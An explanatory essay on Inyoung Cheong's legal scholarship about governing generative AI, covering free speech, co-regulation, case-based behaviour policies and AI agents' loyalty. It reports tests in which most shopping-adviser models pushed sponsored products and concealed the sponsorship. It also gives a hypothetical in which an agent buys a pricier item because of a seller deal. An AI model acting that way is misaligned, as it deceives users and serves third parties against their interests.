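# Inyoung Cheong on law and public participation in governing AI

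## Cheong's background and the problem she addresses

Inyoung Cheong is a legal scholar and former South Korean regulator. She studies who should write the rules for artificial intelligence and how they should do it. Most of her work concerns generative AI, which produces text or images in answer to a user's request, especially the commercial products that a few large companies run. She publishes in law reviews and at computer science conferences.

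Cheong reports eight years of regulatory work in government on her CV, last updated in March 2026. From 2012 to 2016 she was a deputy director at the Korea Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting and communications. She wrote more than 200 statements on how pending bills would affect rights such as press freedom and privacy. She also drafted over 20 bills and regulatory amendments, more than ten of which became law, and led investigations into deceptive advertising by large news organizations. She then held the same rank at the Ministry of Culture, Sports and Tourism until 2019, working on welfare for artists and on public investment in AI and virtual reality for the creative industries.

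Cheong earned a doctorate in law from the University of Washington in 2024. A Fulbright scholarship and a sabbatical grant from the Korean government paid for her first two years there. Her supervisor, Tadayoshi Kohno, is a computer scientist. Later in 2024 she became a postdoctoral researcher at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), and her CV lists the post as running from 2024 to 2026. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, an undated preprint by Cheong, Hua and colleagues that cites work from 2026, lists her affiliations as Princeton and Harvard Law School but gives no title for the Harvard role. Her position in late 2026 is therefore uncertain.

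### Rules for how a model answers

In *My Story*, a page on her website, Cheong describes legal principles as actively shaping what a technology means, whereas law is usually seen as catching up afterwards. In her work on chatbots, much of that shaping happens in model behavior policies, which are written rules and guidelines that shape how an AI model responds. Her papers call such a policy an "LLM policy", after the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

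Suppose a company's policy requires its chatbot to answer legal questions by explaining the general law, without predicting how the user's own case will end. A tenant writes that her landlord has kept her whole deposit because of a scuffed floor, and asks whether she would win in court. The chatbot would explain that landlords generally cannot charge for ordinary wear and tear, but would decline to say whether she would win. Without the ban on predictions, the same model might tell her that she has a strong case and should sue. The tenant has never seen this rule, but it may affect what she does next.

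Some developers write a constitution, a model behavior policy made of general principles, and use it to train the model. Constitutions and other model behavior policies serve alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human values and intentions. Developers mostly decide for themselves which values and whose intentions to follow.

Outsiders help develop AI models but seldom help write the rules. In her dissertation, *Collaborative Approaches to AI Governance*, Cheong (2024) looks at the people who supply human feedback. They judge a model's answers, and training then pushes the model toward the answers they preferred. Companies usually hire them through crowdsourcing platforms or contractors, and they have little contact with the developers and little idea of how their judgments will be used. Companies also often pick the experts who probe a model for weaknesses before release.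 Cheong objects that the whole procedure assumes one universal set of values. When social groups disagree, the training data will still favor someone's view, and it may be hard to tell whether that view is the raters', the developers' or the users'.

### The dilemma between state and company

Cheong's dissertation opens by explaining why she doubts that elected governments can, on their own, write the rules for AI, and why she does not want to leave the job to companies.

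By 2024 the European Union, Canada and the United States all had legislative initiatives on AI, but critics Cheong cites doubted that fixed rules from a central authority could keep pace with the technology. AI systems also operate across the world, beyond the reach of any one country's laws. Some governments preferred to wait, including Japan's, which concluded in 2021 that it did not yet need binding requirements for AI across all sectors.

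In the United States, the First Amendment is a further obstacle because it bars the government from abridging freedom of speech. If a statute specifies what a company's chatbot must or must not say, the company can argue in court that the state is dictating its speech. Cheong has worked on this problem since before her dissertation. In her 2023 law review article, *Freedom of Algorithmic Expression*, she asked whether the algorithms that social media platforms use to moderate content could count as speech.

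Mei (2026), in *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, explains in detail why the company might win. Mei argues that since the 1970s the Supreme Court has moved from protecting the free circulation of information to protecting editorial autonomy, a speaker's control over what to publish and be associated with. Once judges treat ranking, labeling or refusing content as editorial choices, a law that compels or forbids those choices is presumptively unconstitutional. For example, a New York law requires platforms to receive and answer complaints about "hateful" posts, and a court could liken it to the rule in *Wooley v. Maynard* (1977), which forced drivers to display a state motto on their license plates. Mei also holds that AI-generated content is itself protected speech, and that the exceptions for obscenity and fighting words do not easily cover the worst of it. Mei disapproves of these results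 and wants the doctrine rebuilt.

The courts have not settled the matter. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026), a paper from an advocacy group, disagrees with one of the first judges to consider the question, who found that the defendants had failed to explain why a language model's strings of words are speech. If other judges agree with that finding, legislatures will have more room to regulate than Mei expects.

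Cheong answers by reading the First Amendment from the listener's side. In a talk in Paris in February 2025 (reported in Princeton CITP's *Balancing Free Speech & Safety*, 2025), she granted that AI companies could plausibly defeat European-style rules against manipulation if an American legislature copied them. But she also pointed to Supreme Court decisions that she reads as protecting listeners. She finds a right of students to receive information in *Island Trees School District v. Pico*, a 1982 case about books that a school board had removed from its libraries. The Court has also recognized that a "captive audience" need not put up with speech it cannot escape. And when the Court has protected the speech of schools, libraries, religious institutions and the media, Cheong argues, it has almost always done so for the sake of the public that relies on them. She would treat AI companies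 the same way, letting them keep some speech rights within limits that protect people's freedom to form their own ideas. She calls this a "Human-Centered First Amendment".

The precedents offer less support than the proposal needs. Only a plurality of the justices backed the right to receive information in *Pico*, and the defendant there was a public school board. As Cheong's dissertation explains, constitutional rights restrain governments, not private companies. This doesn't defeat her argument, because she is asking judges to weigh listeners' interests when they decide whether a statute may stand, not to let users sue a company under the Constitution. The captive-audience analogy is harder to accept, because a chatbot's user opened the conversation and can close it. Cheong defends the analogy by arguing that about seven companies hold most of the power in the field, so leaving one may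 not be much of an escape.

The free-speech part of the dilemma is mainly American, and contested, but the case against leaving the rules to companies applies more widely. Cheong names Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and DeepMind as the de facto overseers of AI development. She says such companies' user policies often affect daily life at least as much as state-level laws do, though she does not measure this. She objects partly because nobody elected these firms, and she asks whether it is safe for a handful of them to settle conflicts between social groups on their own authority.

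The other part of the problem is financial. Internet companies have a record of sacrificing privacy for targeted advertising, and Cheong expects similar pressure on AI safety. A careful developer can lose customers to a rival that has lower standards and a faster, cheaper or more entertaining product. Small firms may not be able to afford human feedback, testing and monitoring.

Later evidence partly supports her view. Cheong and colleagues cite leaked internal guidelines from Meta that allowed its chatbot personas to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. These guidelines were a written policy on model behavior, and they show how bad a rule can be when a company writes it in private. Cheong and colleagues also cite tests by Wu and colleagues (2026) of 23 language models acting as shopping advisers. Most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed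 the sponsorship. The tests show how readily a model will favor a seller over the user, but not how often companies use their models this way.

### Co-design and co-regulation

According to Cheong, governments and companies have both begun to see that neither is well placed to govern AI alone. Governments depend on companies for information and expertise. Companies want outside advice, partly for ethical reasons and partly to comply with the law and avoid controversy. Cheong considers two existing methods for sharing the work.

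Co-design means bringing outside stakeholders into the design of one company's or organization's AI system. It grew out of Scandinavian research in the 1970s and 1980s that aimed to give workers a say over wages and the division of tasks, and designers later applied it to city planning and software. The older name, "participatory design", suggests grassroots participation by users and marginalized communities. Cheong's version relies more on experts, and the participants in her case study are legal professionals. She acknowledges that her research lacks direct input from end users.

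Co-regulation means that government, industry and civil society jointly make and enforce rules that apply across several companies. Cheong traces it to the 1980s and 1990s, when governments in Europe and the United States sold public assets, loosened direct control and let private bodies take part in rule-making. She reproduces a survey of online content rules by the scholar Robert Gorwa, which includes several arrangements of this kind. One is the European Union's 2018 Code of Practice on Disinformation, which Gorwa classes as the joint work of state and firms.

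Cheong borrows Cary Coglianese and Evan Mendelson's division of regulation into four parts: a target, a regulator, a command and a consequence for disobeying or complying. These parts help show how the two methods differ in practice. A company that invites lawyers to help write its chatbot's policy is both regulator and target, and the method includes no penalty if the company later drops their advice. Co-regulation can supply the missing consequence because its rules come with outside enforcement. But a rule that has to fit every company will be too general to settle how one product should answer one kind of question.

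Cheong therefore combines them in a two-level system, with co-design for individual products and co-regulation for the whole industry. In the tenant's case, an industry-wide rule might require every chatbot to make clear that it is not a lawyer. Each company would then work out with practicing lawyers how far its product should go into the facts of a dispute.

Cheong's evidence for combining co-design and co-regulation is indirect. Her dissertation studies co-design through workshops on AI legal advice, and co-regulation through online news and web comics in South Korea. She argues that the two would work well together on a single AI system, but she has not yet observed this.

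### Her main positions, and which of them are hers alone

Throughout this work, Cheong holds that existing American law leaves many harms from generative AI without a remedy, and that government, industry and civil society should make rules together to help close the gaps. She also holds that legal reasoning, especially deciding from concrete cases, can help settle how a model should answer. In her view, professionals and the public should help write the rules, and the context should determine who takes part and how much say they have, but the company should make the final decision and be accountable for it.

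Cheong reached some of these conclusions with co-authors. She is the sole author of her dissertation and of two law review articles, *Freedom of Algorithmic Expression* and *Epistemic and Emotional Harms of Generative AI*, the second of which develops the Human-Centered First Amendment. According to *Good News / Bad News*, a timeline on her website, the *Michigan Technology Law Review* accepted that second article in November 2025. The dissertation's account of legal history, however, comes from *Safeguarding Human Values*, a paper she wrote with Kohno and the computer scientist Aylin Caliskan and reprints in full as an appendix. Its study of legal advice overlaps with a paper she wrote with four co-authors.

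Cheong is the first author of both those papers and of the preprint on AI agents, so it is reasonable to read their arguments as close to her own. K. J. Kevin Feng is first author of *Case Repositories*, which proposes deciding how AI should behave by comparison with cases that people have already judged, and of *PolicyPad*, which concerns the collaborative drafting of behavior policies. Jimin Mun is first author of *Particip-AI*, which surveys the public about future uses of AI. Cheong is one of several co-authors on each of these three, so a claim that appears only in them belongs to the team. The call for calibrated participation, her most distinctive view on who should write the rules, comes from her dissertation.

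## Where existing law falls short, and shared regulation as a remedy

Cheong's case for shared rules depends partly on how much American law can already do, since new rules are less urgent if the people a chatbot harms can sue its maker and win. In *Safeguarding human values*, Cheong, Caliskan and Kohno (2024) imagined five harmful AI products and worked out how a lawsuit over each would go.

### Five invented products

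The scenarios came from a workshop with ten experts in computer security, machine learning, language processing and law, including Cheong and Kohno. Using an exercise from security research, the group listed possible uses of generative AI, the people each use would affect, the data behind it, and its likely good and bad effects. The authors turned the most worrying ideas into scenarios. Cheong did the preliminary legal research, and three outside legal experts commented on the analysis.

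For each scenario, the authors considered seven bodies of law: the Constitution, civil rights, defamation, product liability, privacy, intentional infliction of emotional distress, and deepfakes. Of the 35 combinations, they rated none "likely" to hold the company accountable, nine "maybe", and 26 "unlikely".

| Product | What happens | Laws rated "maybe" |
|---|---|---|
| FancyEdu | Only rich public school districts can afford an AI tutor, and their students pull ahead | None |
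| SecretEdu | A free tutoring app turns students against LGBTQIA+ people, and some students attack them | Product liability |
| Argumenta | Online communities fine-tune a writing tool, which then produces abuse of particular people | Defamation, privacy |
| MemoryMate | A user becomes obsessed with an AI replica of a former partner and self-harms | Product liability, privacy, emotional distress |
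| MemoryMate+ | The replica also offers sex, without the former partner's knowledge | Privacy, emotional distress, deepfakes |

In the MemoryMate scenario, a company builds a replica of Riley's former partner, Alex, with Alex's voice and mannerisms, to help Riley get over the breakup. Riley becomes obsessed and withdraws from real relationships. Riley's family asks the company to deactivate the account, but it refuses, citing its contract with Riley. Riley develops severe depression and is hospitalized after self-harming.

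Riley's best claim is under product liability, the law on defective goods. Riley can argue that the replica was dangerous by design and that the company ignored a warning. But Riley must also prove that the replica caused the injury, which the breakup might explain just as well. The claim also requires a physical injury, so the authors think it would fail if Riley had spent two years alone with the replica, miserable but physically unhurt. None of the laws they consider gives the family a clear way to make the company close the account in time.

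Alex never used the product, and the available privacy claims depend on where Alex lives. Illinois requires companies to get informed consent before collecting voiceprints or facial geometry, and people can claim statutory damages if a company doesn't. California's privacy act covers the contents of messages and information about a person's sex life. Elsewhere Alex may have no such protection. With MemoryMate+, Alex could also sue for emotional distress or under a 2019 California law on sexual deepfakes. Criminal law is little help because the stalking statutes require an intent to threaten, which Riley didn't have.

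All these ratings assume that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act does not apply. This 1996 law shields online platforms from most lawsuits over content their users post. Cheong and colleagues think it doesn't cover chatbots, because a model composes its own answers, whereas a search engine points to other people's pages. The two legislators who wrote the law have also said it should not protect products like ChatGPT. But judges have often read the law broadly, even protecting Google when its automated summary of court cases contained false accusations of child indecency. If they do the same for chatbots, most of the nine "maybes" will disappear too. Cheong and colleagues therefore find large gaps even without counting what may be the companies' best defense.

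The tally doesn't measure how often the law fails in practice, because the authors wrote the scenarios to highlight threats to values such as autonomy and dignity, and deliberately left out intellectual property.

### Suing after the harm, or regulating before it

Cheong and colleagues trace the gaps to an American preference for settling problems through lawsuits. In an adversarial system, people sue after they are harmed, and judges develop the law one dispute at a time. In a regulatory system, the legislature has an agency set standards in advance. To reduce air pollution, for example, Congress could let residents sue a factory for damages, or create an agency to set emission limits and monitor the factory. The United States uses both methods, but it has mostly avoided regulating internet companies in advance.

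Lawsuits let a judge consider the facts of each case, and they don't require legislators to predict how a technology will develop. But Riley can sue only after getting hurt, and then has to explain the workings of a system that only the company can inspect. A regulator could instead require the company to obtain Alex's consent and to act on warnings from families. The Illinois and California statutes already do some of this by giving companies clear instructions and sparing victims from having to prove how much harm they suffered.

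The authors propose a "Responsible AI Legal Framework" that would supplement lawsuits. It would turn threatened values into legal rights. In the boldest version, constitutional rights would bind powerful companies as well as the government, and would include positive rights such as the right to education. The authors admit this would be difficult. Congress could create rights by statute instead, as it did when it banned racial discrimination in restaurants and hotels.

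The framework also includes safety regulation, with outside audits of training data, assessments before release, monitoring afterwards, and grants to help more developers take part. It would also make lawsuits easier to win by letting courts presume that an AI system caused the damage unless the company showed otherwise. This idea comes from a proposed European directive that the European Commission withdrew in 2025. A company could still defend itself by proving that it took reasonable precautions.

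The presumption would help Riley a good deal, since causation is the weakest point in Riley's claim. It would not help the students without FancyEdu, because American law gives them no right to an equally good tutor.

### From algorithms as speech to the user's mind

Safety regulation of chatbots raises a First Amendment problem because it partly governs what they may tell their users. Cheong's answer has changed since 2023.

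In *Freedom of Algorithmic Expression* (2023), Cheong proposed three conditions for treating an algorithm as speech. Its designers must intend it to communicate messages, the messages must convey ideas or emotions beyond merely running the service, and they must represent the company's own standpoint. She concluded that social media algorithms often qualify, but that this should not rule out regulation. Before the 1970s, she argued, the Supreme Court also considered the democratic value of the speech, whether people had another forum, and the inequality between speakers and audiences. On those grounds, a legislature could require dominant platforms to disclose more about their algorithms.

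Cheong expected the Supreme Court to favor the platforms, and in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) it largely did. The decision concerned the Florida and Texas laws that had prompted her article, both of which limited platforms' freedom to remove content. Lower courts had reached very different conclusions about these laws, according to the Civitas Institute, a research center. The Court sent both cases back for further analysis, but the majority treated a platform's choices about what to show in a feed as expressive.

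By 2024 Cheong was writing more about effects on the user's mind. In *Manipulative Technologies, Privacy, and Free Speech Values*, a manuscript from that April, she followed the legal scholar Helen Norton in defining manipulation as hidden influence on a listener's decisions for the speaker's advantage. This distinguishes it from persuasion, which is open; coercion, which is obvious to its victim; and deception, which involves a false statement. In *AI Manipulation and Individual Autonomy* (October 2024), she dropped the requirement that anyone intend the influence. A model can absorb a bias from its training data and pass it on to users without anyone planning it.

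Princeton CITP reported that in her Paris talk a few months later, she called such dangers "cognitive threats". AI might intrude on people's intimate thoughts, exploit their emotional weaknesses and change their beliefs, until they gradually lose the ability to think independently.

The best evidence she cites is an experiment in which more than 1,500 people wrote about how social media affects society. Some used a writing assistant that researchers had biased for or against social media, and it shifted both their writing and their attitudes. This shows that a slanted assistant can change opinions, but not that ordinary chatbots do so or that the change lasts. Cheong's definition of manipulation is also so broad that a ban based on it could prohibit a lot of harmless help, since teachers and books influence people in ways they don't fully notice.

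Cheong thinks that eliminating AI manipulation entirely is unrealistic, so she does not propose a ban. She suggests "AI Subject Review Boards", modeled on the Institutional Review Boards that examine university researchers' plans before they experiment on people. She also suggests professional ethics rules for AI developers, like those for doctors and lawyers. The comparison to research is reasonable in that AI companies also expose people to effects they may not understand. But an ethics board usually approves one study with a fixed plan, whereas a chatbot can change with every update. An AI board would have to keep reviewing the product after release, and someone would have to give it the power to stop a launch.

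The article on the Human-Centered First Amendment appeared under a new title, *Conversational AI and Human-Centered First Amendment* (2026). In it, Cheong distinguishes three kinds of institutions that claim First Amendment protection. Those built on a conviction have ideological autonomy, self-selecting communities have associational autonomy, and those that manage discourse without a particular viewpoint have organizational autonomy. She puts most chatbot providers in the third group and argues that requiring them to be transparent and to reduce harm does not burden their freedom of expression.

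This is a change from 2023, when her test would have let a company strengthen its claim by building more of its own values into the product. Cheong now rejects tests that depend on how much a company controls its model's outputs. She warns that companies could redescribe safety guardrails and alignment as editorial choices, and protection would then depend on how the model was engineered. But her new categories have a similar weakness. A developer that trains its model on a published constitution could say that it does have a viewpoint, and claim ideological autonomy.

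### Listeners' rights against regulation

The most serious objection to Cheong's argument also starts from listeners. TechFreedom argues from the public's right to information, which does not depend on there being a human speaker. *The Listener's First Amendment*, a law review article, likewise argues that a user's right to receive a chatbot's output should trigger constitutional scrutiny whether or not the machine counts as a speaker. If so, a state that restricts a chatbot's answers may violate the users' rights, whatever kind of institution the company is. EFF, a digital-rights group on whose board Kohno was serving in 2024, warns that without protection the government could ban chatbots that criticize it.

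Cheong answers that the right to receive information exists so that people can form their own ideas, and that hidden manipulation interferes with this. Her answer works well for transparency rules, such as one that makes a shopping chatbot reveal its sponsor, which gives users more information and takes none away. It works less well for rules to reduce harm, because officials would have to decide which influences are harmful. A government that wanted to silence a chatbot that criticized it could call the chatbot's answers manipulative. Her theory would need a narrow definition of harm to rule this out.

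Cheong's argument does not depend on the legal scholar Peter Salib's stronger claim that AI outputs are nobody's protected speech because no one with First Amendment rights communicates through them.

Judges could also uphold some rules without adopting a new theory. For restrictions on commercial speech, such as advertising, they generally use the test from *Central Hudson*, a 1980 Supreme Court case. Misleading commercial speech gets no protection. To restrict other commercial speech, the government must have a substantial interest, and the restriction must directly advance it without going further than necessary. LawAI, a research institute, explains that laws survive this test more easily than strict scrutiny, the most demanding standard. *Zauderer* review, which covers compelled disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial", is more permissive still, and most laws survive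 it.

A rule that a chatbot must tell users it is not a lawyer might well pass *Zauderer* review. But a rule against encouraging emotional dependence would be harder to defend under *Zauderer*, because most of what a companion chatbot tells its user is not advertising.

The courts have given little guidance. In 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss a lawsuit against the maker of Character.AI, a companion chatbot, over a teenager's suicide. She let the company assert its users' First Amendment rights, but was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. AEI, a think tank, criticized her for relying on a lone opinion by Justice Barrett in *Moody*, which concerned algorithms that select other people's posts. The Character.AI lawsuit settled without a definitive answer, according to AEI's *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs*.

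Cheong had predicted that such lawsuits would not do enough, because the family would have to prove that the company foresaw the risk and that the chatbot directly caused the harm. The settlement left that prediction untested, but it suggests that a lawsuit can pressure a company before anyone has proved causation.

### Korean comics and news

To study how shared regulation works, Cheong went back to South Korea, where government and industry jointly regulate online news and web comics. For her dissertation, she interviewed 15 creators, platform executives, government officials and staff of the co-regulators, the bodies that decide cases about harmful content. She also drew on observation and documents. She asked creators whom they saw as the greatest threat to their freedom of expression, and officials whether they had ever used their powers and, if not, what had worried them. Her questions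 for co-regulators covered where their funding came from, how they recruited their decision-makers and how they enforced decisions.

She compared the two industries using a model of collaborative governance by the political scientists Chris Ansell and Alison Gash. The model has four elements: starting conditions, such as unequal power or a history of conflict; institutional design, meaning who may take part and under what rules; leadership that can keep the participants working together; and the collaborative process, in which participants build trust and commitment. According to Ansell and Gash, people who can get what they want elsewhere, for example in court, will cooperate only if they feel they depend on one another.

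Co-regulation worked better in comics than in news. Cheong concludes from her case studies that its success depends heavily on context, and that sharing responsibility can make it unclear who is accountable. If no participant will take responsibility for a failure, ordinary regulation may work better.

The comparison covers only two industries in one country, and both publish finished works that a reviewer can read. A chatbot writes a new answer for each user in private, so a co-regulator for AI would have to judge policies, test results and samples of conversations. That would require much more access to the company.

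### Obstacles to co-regulating AI

For AI, Cheong foresees problems with free speech, antitrust law, free riding, representation and funding. The free-speech problem returns when the government attaches penalties to an industry's rules. A voluntary code largely avoids this problem, but lacks the outside enforcement that makes co-regulation useful.

Antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrict competition, and a shared safety standard can look like one if it slows everyone's products. This gives cautious company lawyers a reason to keep executives out of joint talks.

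Co-regulation has an advantage over a private pact because the government helps write the rules and so can tell competitors which safety matters they may discuss. This guidance would reduce the risk of antitrust suits but not remove it, because customers and rivals can also sue.

A company that ignores a voluntary code can free ride, avoiding the cost of complying while still benefiting if the code makes people trust chatbots more. Lawsuits can make ignoring the code more expensive. Cheong and colleagues propose a defense that would let a company escape liability by showing that it followed the industry's best practices, which would be harder for a company that had ignored the code. Companies that already pay to comply also have good reason to want rules that bind their rivals.

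The ratings in the five-scenario study cover seven bodies of law but leave out one source of such pressure, consumer protection law, which lets a government agency act against misleading claims about a product. The paper notes elsewhere that the Federal Trade Commission reached a five-billion-dollar settlement with Facebook in 2019 over a data breach, and that in 2023 it began investigating OpenAI over inaccurate information from ChatGPT. An agency has investigators and money that Riley lacks. And because misleading commercial speech has no First Amendment protection, a case about how a company advertises its chatbot, unlike one about the chatbot's answers, avoids much of the dispute over whether the chatbot's output is speech. Existing law may therefore reach somewhat further than the ratings suggest.

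Lawsuits do less to solve the problems of representation and funding. An AI co-regulator would need people to speak for users, who have no obvious association to represent them. It would also need a budget, but it may be reluctant to punish companies that fund it, and it may look like a censor if the government pays.

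## Legal reasoning as a way to decide how AI should behave

Whether a company or a co-regulator writes a chatbot's rules, someone has to work out how they apply to a particular question. American judges do this partly by comparing a new dispute with earlier ones. Cheong and her co-authors have applied this method, known as case-based reasoning, to model behavior policies.

### How to build a case repository

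In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) propose collecting realistic user questions and people's judgments on how an AI should answer them. They developed the method for legal advice.

The team started with 33 "seed" cases. Many came from r/legaladvice, a Reddit forum where people describe their legal problems. In one case, the owner of a mobile game company asks what the company's legal strategy should be. The company has millions of American players. Its games are free, but it runs ads and sells user data.

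Experts then consider several kinds of answer to each case and explain which facts affect their choice. For the game company, the lawyers wanted to know whether it operated in states with privacy laws, whether any players were minors, what data it collected, what was in its terms of service, and whether the advertisers also collected data.

Next, a language model rewrites each case by varying one of these facts. The team asked GPT-4 for three versions of the game case, in which the advertisers collected no data, collected data separately, or shared data with the company. The rest of the story stayed much the same, so if people want a different answer to the last version, the sharing is probably the reason.

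Crowd workers then judge the cases as members of the public. Each worker sees a case with five possible answers and rates each answer from 1 to 5 on how appropriate it is, how likely it is to harm the worker, and how likely it is to harm other people who ask the same question. Workers can also edit cases that are vague or make no sense.

If a user asked something new, the AI would look for similar cases and follow the judgments attached to them. If it found none, the question could become a new case. The repository is separate from any one model, so developers could use it with several. This last step is still a plan. Nicholas Caputo, a legal researcher who has since begun working with the team, reported in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2025) that nobody had used the method to train or align a language model.

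Feng and colleagues think cases are necessary because general principles are too vague. Telling a model to be helpful, honest and harmless doesn't settle what it should do when communities disagree about what is harmful. The researchers draw on the common law and on casuistry, an older tradition of moral reasoning from the circumstances of particular cases. They also follow the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who thinks people should adjust their principles and their judgments about cases in light of each other. They therefore offer cases as a complement to a constitution.

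Caputo explains the benefit by comparing two models. One has only an instruction to be fair, so it relies on whatever sense of "fair" it absorbed from its training data. The other also has examples of decisions that people consider fair. It still needs some prior idea of fairness, but the examples narrow that idea, and the developer can inspect them.

Vague principles may do better than this suggests. In an experiment Caputo describes, researchers gave a model little more than the instruction to do what is good for humanity. The model behaved quite well and detected harmfulness better than one trained on human feedback. More specific principles mainly gave the researchers finer control. Cases may therefore add the most in fields like law, where a small change in the facts can change the right answer.

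### What the lawyers wanted

Cheong, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But…*, describe the expert step in detail. In August 2023 they held seven Zoom workshops with 20 legal experts: twelve attorneys, four law professors, three law students and a researcher. In each workshop, participants received 20 cases drawn at random from the 33, which were on topics including family law, criminal procedure, housing and employment. They had 10 to 15 minutes to pick a few cases and decide how a general-purpose chatbot should respond, then discussed their choices for about half an hour.

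They could write their own response or choose from seven strategies:

1. Show a content warning.
2. Refuse to answer.
3. Express sympathy, then refuse.
4. Provide relevant information without an opinion.
5. Help the user work through the question, for example by asking for more facts.
6. Help the user work through possible outcomes.
7. Recommend an action.

Nobody chose the content warning, and few wanted the chatbot to recommend an action. Most choices fell in the middle of the list.

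The authors drew 25 considerations from the discussions and sorted them into four groups, although the subtotals in their text add up to 24.

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| The user | Age, location, income, legal knowledge, intentions, reliability |
| The question | Missing facts, what is at stake, which state's law applies, what kind of answer the user wants |
| The AI's capabilities | Accuracy, awareness of context, confidentiality, accountability, bias |
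| Effects | Emotional or practical harm to the user, harm to other people |

Some of these considerations would be hard to derive from a general principle. One attorney pointed out that people can often act on legal advice immediately, by firing an employee or filing a complaint, whereas a patient usually needs a professional to carry out a treatment. Others noted that advice is useless if it requires money the user doesn't have or travel the user can't manage.

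The experts agreed much more about what mattered than about what the chatbot should write. Some opposed any use of chatbots for legal questions. The most popular idea was that a chatbot should behave like a lawyer at a first meeting, asking questions until the user's problem is clear.

Cheong and colleagues also report that experts who used AI more in general were more open to tailored answers. They scored each expert from 0, for a content warning, to 6, for a recommended action. General AI use predicted a higher score (p = 0.037), but AI use at work predicted a lower one (p = 0.054), and the two together were not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.081). The 14 regular users averaged about 4.2 and the six occasional users 3.5. One law professor who scored 1 accounts for most of that gap, so this finding is weak.

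The study has other limits. All but two of the experts were based in the United States, and they were judging models of the GPT-4 period. Several worried about invented court cases and stale training data, but these objections may be weaker now that models are far more capable. The study also included no clients, and someone who can't afford a lawyer might prefer an imperfect prediction to none.

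For a developer, the study's biggest gap is that it does not show how each consideration should change the answer. For example, it identifies a user's age as relevant but does not explain how an answer to a 15-year-old should differ. The public ratings in a full repository might supply this guidance.

### Where information becomes opinion

Most of the experts accepted a chatbot that provides legal information but had reservations about one that gives a legal opinion. Cheong and colleagues explain the difference using IRAC (issue, rule, analysis, conclusion), a method that law schools teach for analyzing a problem.

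In one of the experts' examples, a person drinks, gets into the driver's seat of a car in a parking lot, and falls asleep. He might ask a chatbot whether he has committed a crime in Washington State.

- **Issue:** Can sleeping in a parked car after drinking count as driving under the influence?
- **Rule:** Washington prohibits driving under the influence.
- **Analysis:** He was drunk and in the driver's seat, but he was asleep and the car was parked.
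- **Conclusion:** A court would, or would not, convict him.

On this view, the issue and the rule are information, while the analysis and the conclusion are opinion. The experts advised against giving opinions, which also included predicting his chances in court, recommending what he should do next, and weighing the costs and benefits of his options.

The line is unstable because the chatbot can't pick a rule without considering the facts. Suppose the state also punishes drunk people for being in control of a parked car. If the chatbot mentions this rule to a man who was asleep at the wheel, it has partly answered his question. If it leaves the rule out, its answer may be accurate but still mislead him. Follow-up questions make the problem worse because a chatbot that asks where the keys were is already applying the law to his situation. One attorney said, "You're starting to make the AI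 become your lawyer."

Institutions have also struggled to separate legal information from legal advice. Texas guidelines let court staff explain how to file a small claims action, but not say whether it would be better than an ordinary civil action. In 1966 a Connecticut court found that a booklet on trusts and taxes amounted to legal opinion, even though a booklet can't respond to a reader's own facts.

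### Licenses, confidentiality and accountability

The distinction matters because American states prohibit the unauthorized practice of law, which means giving legal advice without a license, and many attach criminal penalties. California, for example, lets paralegals gather facts and retrieve information but not give legal advice. Courts have not historically punished people for providing information, so a chatbot that states the relevant legal rule and stops there faces less legal risk. One attorney in the workshops thought uncontrolled chatbot advice already violates these prohibitions. Critics of the prohibitions say they keep affordable help from people who need it.

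The study describes the law as of 2024, and officials have since taken different approaches. Cheong and colleagues note in their preprint on AI agents that New York has advanced a bill that would prohibit chatbots from giving legal or medical advice and let users sue. The Federal Trade Commission took action in 2024 against DoNotPay, which advertised an "AI lawyer". *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) points out that the case concerned exaggerated claims about what the product could do, not the unlicensed practice of law.

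Confidentiality is a more immediate problem for the man in the parking lot. If he tells his lawyer how much he drank, attorney-client privilege generally keeps the conversation out of court. If he tells a chatbot, its provider must hand over the record when it receives a valid subpoena. Cheong and colleagues thought the record would probably be unprotected even if the chatbot ran on his own computer, unless a specific rule shielded it. The experts preferred that the chatbot ask questions to improve its answer, but those questions would also produce evidence against him. They proposed that the chatbot warn users that the conversation is not privileged.

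Clients can also sue lawyers for negligent advice, and lawyers' professional duties apply even to informal suggestions. The experts thought AI companies avoided this accountability through disclaimers and laws that protect online intermediaries. Those laws may offer less protection than the experts assumed, since Cheong's own study of existing law casts doubt on whether Section 230 covers text that a chatbot composes itself.

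### The duty of loyalty

A lawyer must also put the client's interests first. Cheong has since asked whether anyone owes a similar duty to the user of an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks such as booking flights or sending emails. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives an example of disloyalty. A user wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it for $425 and for $450, but chooses the $450 one because the agent's company has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would violate the duty of loyalty, and the user may never learn about the lower price.

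*Agents Aren't Agents* (2025), which Cheong wrote with Robert Mahari, Tobin South, Alex Pentland and Jiaxin Pei, compares AI agents with human agents under American agency law. Under that law, a principal asks an agent to act on the principal's behalf, the agent consents, and the principal keeps the right to control the agent. The agent must act solely for the principal and take no secret profit.

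Cheong and coauthors imagine LitAI, a literary agency that uses AI agents to pitch new writers' manuscripts to publishers. The software can't be a writer's legal agent because it can't make agreements, own property or lose a license. It also takes instructions from the company that trained the model, the company that hosts it, and LitAI, and some of these override the writer's. Complete loyalty to the writer would be dangerous anyway, since the software would then lie or break the law on request. Cheong and coauthors conclude that LitAI itself would have to be the agent, with full responsibility for what its software does.

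LitAI might still steer authors toward publishers that are its business partners. That would be an ordinary breach of loyalty, but LitAI could narrow the duty in its terms of service, and courts generally uphold such terms if the principal consented. California limits this by licensing literary agencies and forbidding them to split fees with employers. No similar statute covers most of the work AI agents do, such as managing email. The Loyal Agents Initiative's *April 2026 public release* (2026) surveyed the terms of consumer AI products and found none that expressly accepted duties of loyalty.

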